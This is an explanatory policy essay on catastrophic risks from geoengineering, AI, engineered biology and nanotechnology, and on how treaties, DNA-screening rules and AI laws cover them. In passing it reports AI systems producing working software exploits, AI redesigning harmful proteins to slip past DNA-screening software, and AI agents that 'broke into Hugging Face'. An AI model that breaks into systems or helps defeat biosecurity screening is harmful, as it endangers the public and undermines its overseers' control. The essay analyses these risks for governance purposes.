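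Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra conclude that whether to use geoengineering depends on whether this double catastrophe is more likely than a catastrophe from climate change alone. If, for illustration, a collapse severe enough to stop the spraying had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one over a century would be about 10 percent. The collapse would be terrible even without geoengineering, so only the deaths that the heat would cause among the survivors count against it.

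Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a sudden stop would be easier to avoid than many people assume. Several countries could keep spare aircraft, and they would have some months to restart spraying before the temperature rose much. This argument holds for sabotage, a strike or a political quarrel, but much less for a collapse that disables every country able to spray, the case Baum and his co-authors considered. A programme that cooled the Earth only slightly would also cause a smaller shock when it ended.

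Luke Iseman, a founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, was the first to try spraying in earnest, and he was a much smaller actor than the optimistic country in the unilateralist's curse example. In 2022 he released two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. In response, Mexico announced a ban on such experiments. Make Sunsets continued in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to pay for more balloons, and in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its releases.

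Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is better funded and more cautious. It raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, and says it would use the particle only on behalf of governments. The company therefore has a commercial interest in persuading governments to start using it.

Neither company could cool the planet by itself, because noticeable cooling would take millions of tonnes of material a year. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost more than $2 billion a year and require a new kind of aircraft making thousands of flights. A few people can cause a diplomatic dispute by launching a balloon, but the particles don't multiply as germs do, and any government with radar would notice the aircraft needed for a larger programme. The small-group argument therefore fits geoengineering badly, and a coalition of determined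 states is a more realistic worry.

### AI for defence

AI's protective results are easiest to measure in software repair. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws the organizers hadn't known about.

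Later models did the same with software that millions of people use. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. When Anthropic asked the model to turn flaws it had found into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. At that point AI seemed more useful to defenders than attackers.

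The advantage didn't last long. A month later, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 181 working attacks in a comparable test. It also said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, more than 99 percent of which were still unrepaired. Anthropic gave the model first to a group of companies and software maintainers so they could begin repairs. This is an example of differential technological development, in which defenders have a head start only until open-weight models catch up.

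Defenders may still win in the long run, because a program has a limited number of flaws and each repair is permanent. But old hospital equipment and industrial controls may never receive the repairs. We can't tell from the number of flaws AI has found whether it has reduced catastrophic risk overall. For that, attacks able to disable a power grid or a health system must have become less likely, and nobody has shown that they have.

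There is less evidence that these technologies help detect outbreaks. On 31 December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot's software flagged an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. The human editors of ProMED, an email service for disease specialists, had sent a warning the day before, and neither alert stopped the pandemic. In 2025 Google researchers reported that an AI system had written 14 forecasting programs that predicted American Covid-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Such forecasts could help hospitals prepare for a known disease, but they don't detect new ones.

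AI has also begun to produce drugs, though none of the examples here has yet protected anyone from an epidemic. Insilico Medicine used it to design a treatment for a fatal lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials may show a smaller benefit. The same year, MIT researchers reported two AI-designed antibiotics that worked in mice against drug-resistant infections. A Stanford team's AI agents designed 92 small antibody fragments against the Covid-19 virus, two of which bound better to recent variants in the laboratory.

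AI design tools can also weaken safeguards. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. An attacker who can keep trying could still get one of the other 3 percent through.

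AI may also save less time in the next pandemic than its supporters hope. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days without the AI systems of 2026, and testing and production took almost all of the remaining time. Better design tools would matter more for a virus such as HIV, for which scientists have sought an effective vaccine for decades. For a virus that is easier to target, faster trials would probably save more lives than a better AI model.

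## How existing law joins or separates the three

Wilson wrote in 2013, when he proposed his joint treaty, that the catastrophic risks of the three technologies were "almost entirely unregulated at the international level". Governments have passed many laws since then, but nearly all are national or European, and no treaty yet covers all three technologies. The table lists the main instruments as of December 2026.

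| Instrument | Technologies | Who has duties under it | Force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins | 189 states | Binding | No inspectors, but members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Living modified organisms | Over 170 states, not including the US | Binding | A committee that mostly advises |
| US DNA-screening policy, 2026 | Synthetic DNA and RNA | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Condition of funding, fully in force from October 2027 | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion |
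| UK screening guidance, 2024 | Synthetic DNA and RNA | Suppliers and customers | Voluntary | None |
| EU Biotech Act | Biotechnology, including synthetic DNA | Companies that make or sell DNA in the EU | Proposal | Audits, and fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |
| EU chemicals law (REACH) | Chemicals, including nanomaterials | Manufacturers and importers | Binding | National penalties and sales bans |
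| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose AI | Developers | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The most capable AI models | Their developers, mainly the largest | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The most capable AI models | Large developers | Binding from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
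| White House accord, 2026 | Advanced AI | Six companies | Voluntary | None |
| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | All states | Binding | A committee that monitors but can't punish |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Any technology that poses a catastrophic risk | Federal agencies | Binding duty to assess and plan | Reports to Congress |

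### Biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up, without exception, any equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins in an attack. Whether a germ is legal therefore depends on what its owner wants it for. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same anthrax becomes illegal if its government plans to use it in a war.

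Members didn't have to amend this wording when biologists learned to write DNA, and they have agreed that the convention applies to germs however people make them. It would presumably cover mirror bacteria built as a weapon. But the convention, though it is the most important treaty on dangerous biology, has very little to do with accidents. It wouldn't cover a scientist who made mirror bacteria out of curiosity, and it didn't cover the ferret experiments with bird flu, which had a peaceful purpose.

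It is also hard to tell a laboratory's purpose by inspecting it, because vaccine makers and weapon makers use much of the same equipment. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, points out that the convention has no independent inspection body, which helps to explain how the Soviet Union could expand its programme after signing. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but only a little over half do. Any member can ask the Security Council to investigate another, though each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself. Russia tried this in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

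Governments came closest to agreeing on inspections in 2001, after more than six years of negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that visits would probably not detect cheating but might expose drug companies' secrets and its own defensive research. It remained a member of the convention, but the talks collapsed without its support.

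The American objection had some merit, since a few announced visits a year might well have missed a hidden programme. But visits would have made cheating harder, and without them there were no inspections for 25 years.

In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to look at compliance and verification again, which hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software might detect suspicious patterns in trade records or satellite images, but it could not easily infer what a scientist intends to do with a germ that is legal to possess.

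AI is also a reason for the talks. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks, as well as threats to farming and military equipment. Members could do this within a treaty that covers only biology, because a biological weapon designed with the help of AI is still a biological weapon. Their next review conference is due by 2027.

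### Organisms that cross borders

The Cartagena Protocol, part of the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living organisms modified by biotechnology. Its main procedure applies when someone first exports such an organism for release into another country's environment, for example as seed. The exporter has to notify the importing country, which can assess the risk and refuse the import. It can refuse even if the science is uncertain, so the protocol is one of the treaties that already contain a form of the precautionary principle.

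The procedure does not cover organisms that stay in the country where they were made. It also exempts organisms being sent to sealed laboratories, where the most dangerous ones usually go. If a modified flu virus escaped from a Dutch laboratory and seemed likely to reach Belgium, the Netherlands would have to warn Belgium, but the warning might come too late to be much use. The United States, which has one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, never joined the treaty.

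Diplomats wrote the protocol mainly with crops in mind, and it is reasonable for them. A country can refuse a shipment of modified maize, but it can't keep out a pandemic that way, so contagious germs should be regulated at the laboratory that makes them or the company that supplies the DNA.

### Orders for DNA

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA have checked some of their orders since the late 2000s. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace the practice partly to 2006, when somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not adequately vetted the order. These checks were voluntary for years. The US government published guidance in 2010 but had no way to enforce it.

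In 2024 the Biden administration made checks on DNA sequences a condition of federal research money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) at first, and those of 50 or more from October 2026. Before the second stage began, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

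NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which appeared on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A new DNA-making machine must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. This restriction on machines resembles the control that Church suggested and Wilson adopted.

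The main improvement is that somebody will test whether the checks work. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, and the government could not reliably tell a careful company from a careless one. One researcher's violation can now count against the whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to watch their purchases.

The policy doesn't apply to people who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done without it. The horsepox project would have escaped this policy as it escaped earlier ones. Even a universal rule might have let the order through, because the customers were known virologists with a legitimate purpose. Checks on DNA orders are meant to stop people who shouldn't have a virus, and are much less useful against a qualified scientist's bad decision.

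*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms from an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the minimum length leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many DNA-making machines are already in use, and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. She adds that there are other ways to modify a germ. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified checks real progress but doubts whether NIST will have the money to do its part in time.

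Only Congress can extend the duty to private buyers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis companies to carry out checks. The bill would also order a review of all federal biosecurity powers to find gaps, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

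DNA suppliers mostly want the law to require checks on orders. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads a supplier that pays for checks and can lose orders to competitors that don't. His company would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on everyone, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules might also favour large suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply. They count 18 federal actions on the subject since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, though their list includes letters, reports and bills that never passed.

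Britain published guidance in October 2024 that nucleic acid suppliers can ignore without penalty. It says suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Customers should say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern.

The European Union may end up with the strictest rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out checks, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit the companies. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

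The Biotech Act is mainly meant to help European companies compete, and safety is only a small part of it. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that all the parties welcomed its general aims in a debate in the Austrian parliament that October, though one member passed on a warning from Austria's provinces about giving the Commission more power. A companion directive covers modified micro-organisms and the processing of human organs. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reports that EU governments have agreed a position on the directive that would limit a company's first permission to sell a modified micro-organism to ten years. The governments also dropped the phrase "low-risk" for organisms that qualify for faster approval, so that people wouldn't assume all the others were high-risk.

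None of these rules applies worldwide. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* observes that how closely an order is checked may depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. China has no national rule, although it has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Some of the largest Chinese suppliers say they follow the industry's voluntary standard.

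American demand may lead foreign suppliers to screen DNA orders without a treaty. The United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think an American mandate could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. Their estimate assumes a law that covers the whole American market. The policy of November 2026 covers only part of it, so it will affect a smaller share of orders.

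### Nanomaterials

The law on nanotechnology is mostly the law on chemicals. Under the EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and provide safety data. Since 2020, companies have also had to describe any nanoscale forms separately. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviews new chemicals before they go on sale, and in 2017 it required a one-time report from companies that made or processed certain nanoscale materials.

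In the EU, a cosmetics company generally has to notify the Commission six months before it sells a product with a new nanomaterial, and the label must mark the ingredient as "nano". In November 2026 EU ministers approved changes to several chemical laws, including further measures on nanomaterials in cosmetics. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* describes the package as mainly an attempt to reduce paperwork. The package also postpones new labelling rules for chemicals until 2030.

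These laws suit existing nanomaterials but would be almost useless against a machine that copied itself. Freitas's first replicator would weigh far less than the one tonne at which registration is required. The Biological Weapons Convention wouldn't clearly apply either, because a diamond machine is neither a germ nor a toxin. Wilson's complaint about missing law is still accurate for molecular manufacturing, though the gap matters less while the technology doesn't exist.

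### AI laws that bring in biology

AI legislation is newer, and it goes furthest in connecting two of the three technologies, by defining the disasters that an AI developer must try to prevent.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must examine four risks in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, help with hacking, and harmful manipulation of people.

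The code's two concerns about weapons are whether a model makes an attack possible for more people and whether it makes the worst attack more damaging. Anthropic separates the same two concerns in its thresholds for known and novel weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026.

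California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

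SB 53 sets a very low threshold for "catastrophic" at fifty deaths. The smallest global catastrophe in Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples kills 10 million people, 200,000 times as many. The low threshold makes sense in a statute, because a developer that looks for smaller disasters is more likely to notice how a larger one could happen. But a company can comply fully with SB 53 without asking whether its model could endanger civilization.

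California's law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk. It covers only AI, although Baum wanted such a rule to cover bioengineering and nanotechnology too.

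New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it after it passed to largely match California's law, including its treatment of biological weapons. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The future of both state laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

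Neither state law mentions nanotechnology. California's definition lists specific dangers, so it might not apply if a model helped someone design a molecular machine for use as a weapon, unless the machine also counted as a chemical or biological weapon or the model had acted on its own.

Other measures are weaker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Council of Europe opened the first treaty devoted to AI for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries can exclude their national security work.

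The law therefore links AI and biology mostly in one direction. It requires AI developers to consider biological risks but gives DNA suppliers no duties concerning AI models. Suppose an AI company bans a customer who keeps asking how to make a virus more dangerous, and the customer then orders DNA. In California, the company might have to report the incident to the state's emergency services office if it was serious enough. Under the new federal policy, the screening software would report the DNA order to the FBI. Neither rule requires anyone to put the two reports together.

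ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter calling for mandatory checks on DNA orders. The proposal is sensible, but it was also easy for them to support, since most of the burden would fall on another industry. ChinaTalk treats this ease as an advantage and suggests that the United States and China discuss DNA orders in their talks on AI. An agreement on DNA orders would not require either government to give up AI models or chips.

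### Instruments that span technologies

Security Council Resolution 1540 is the closest thing in international law to a rule about small groups. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution concerns "non-state actors", meaning individuals or organizations not acting under a state's lawful authority. Every country must refuse to help them obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and must make it a crime for them to try. Countries must also secure the related materials and control exports.

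Resolution 1540 immediately achieved what Wilson hoped a treaty would, because it binds every member of the United Nations, including those that would never have signed a treaty. It needed no ratification because the Security Council adopted it under its power to respond to threats to peace. Some governments complained that 15 countries had made law for all the rest. The method also depends on the agreement of the five permanent members, two of which, the United States and China, lead the world in AI. They agreed to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, but they would be much less likely to impose limits on themselves.

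The resolution covers several technologies by setting a general duty and leaving each country to write separate controls for uranium, nerve agents and germs. A committee collects reports on what countries have done and arranges help for those that ask for it. The committee can't punish anyone, and many poorer countries have laws that they mostly don't enforce.

The resolution's duties extend to "technology" that could help someone make one of these weapons, provided a treaty or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore bring an AI model that designs germs under the resolution by adding it to its own list, but is not obliged to. The resolution doesn't cover attacks by hackers, however many people they kill, unless they involve one of the three kinds of weapon. It was also written on the assumption that the danger comes from people or organizations, and the agents that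 broke into Hugging Face would be hard to describe as either.

American export controls have a similar structure. A 2018 law required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. The Commerce Department's first list of candidates included both AI and biotechnology, with nanobiology listed under biotechnology. The department then issued controls item by item. In 2021 it restricted certain software for DNA-making machines, and in 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. One office administers both rules, but understanding one would not help an engineer understand the other.

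The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, goes further in joining the subjects. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years at least once every ten years. They must consider pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. FEMA must also plan how to keep the population alive after such a disaster.

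RAND carried out the first assessment, published in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues compared six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they considered how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it might be, how the risk was changing and how good the evidence was. The report covers bioengineering under pandemics, which include engineered diseases, but has no chapter on nanotechnology.

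Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the following decade. The four hazards that depend most on human choices (AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics) share some causes, including rapid technological change and weak international institutions. Willis and colleagues also regard AI as both a danger in itself and something that can worsen the other dangers, which supports Yudkowsky's objection to treating AI as one more item on a list.

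The assessment achieves part of what Baum and Wilson wanted, because one team studied several risks together and asked how they interact. It also gives Congress a basis for deciding whether money would do more good in a virus laboratory or a missile silo. But the Act joins only the assessment of the risks. It creates no licences, inspectors or limits on research, and it leaves existing regulation unchanged. Ten years is also a long time to wait for an update. The first assessment appeared before any developer had rated a model "High" for biological risk, so an official who relied on it in 2034 would have very outdated information about AI.

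### What the record says about a joint regime

Supporters of a joint regime can point to gaps between these laws. The chemicals rules and the weapons convention could both fail to cover a self-copying machine, and there is no binding worldwide ban on mirror bacteria yet. Separate laws tend to cover dangers that people have lobbied about or dealt with before, and nobody is responsible for identifying the others.

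But the most urgent gaps lie within a single technology. The United States has a good system for checking DNA orders, but it doesn't apply to private buyers, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A joint treaty would not automatically fix either problem. Someone would still have to persuade Congress to regulate private laboratories and persuade governments to accept inspections.

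The failure of 2001 makes a joint treaty with inspections look especially unlikely. One country stopped a protocol that dealt only with biology because it worried about its drug companies and defence laboratories. A treaty that also covered AI would add the worries of the AI companies and of every military that uses their models.

Separate treaties do not necessarily work well. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who visit factories all over the world, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none, although each deals with a single kind of weapon. The difference has more to do with what an inspector can usefully look for, and how much inspection governments were willing to accept at the time, than with how many technologies each treaty covers.

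The absence of a joint regime also doesn't prove that the idea is bad. American lawmakers have known about unchecked DNA orders for 20 years and still haven't passed a general law requiring checks, even though the industry has asked for one. If governments can be that slow to adopt a modest measure with few opponents, their failure to adopt a very ambitious one mainly shows that it is difficult.

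The rules with real penalties apply to a specific person or company and a specific act, such as selling DNA without checking the order or failing to report an incident with a large AI model. Laws and resolutions that cover several fields either leave the details to others, as Resolution 1540 does, or require only a study, as the 2022 Act does. Separate rules are also easier to revise. The United States replaced its DNA framework in 2026 without changing any law on AI, and the EU delayed parts of its AI Act without changing its chemicals rules.

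Some government bodies already combine work on DNA screening and AI. NIST will test the software that checks DNA orders, and it also houses the American centre that tests advanced AI models. The British department that published the DNA guidance runs the AI Security Institute. Officials in these bodies can easily ask colleagues whether a new model could design a sequence that the checks would miss. They don't need a treaty for that, but a legal duty to share warnings would help when people working for different governments each see a different sign of the same plot.
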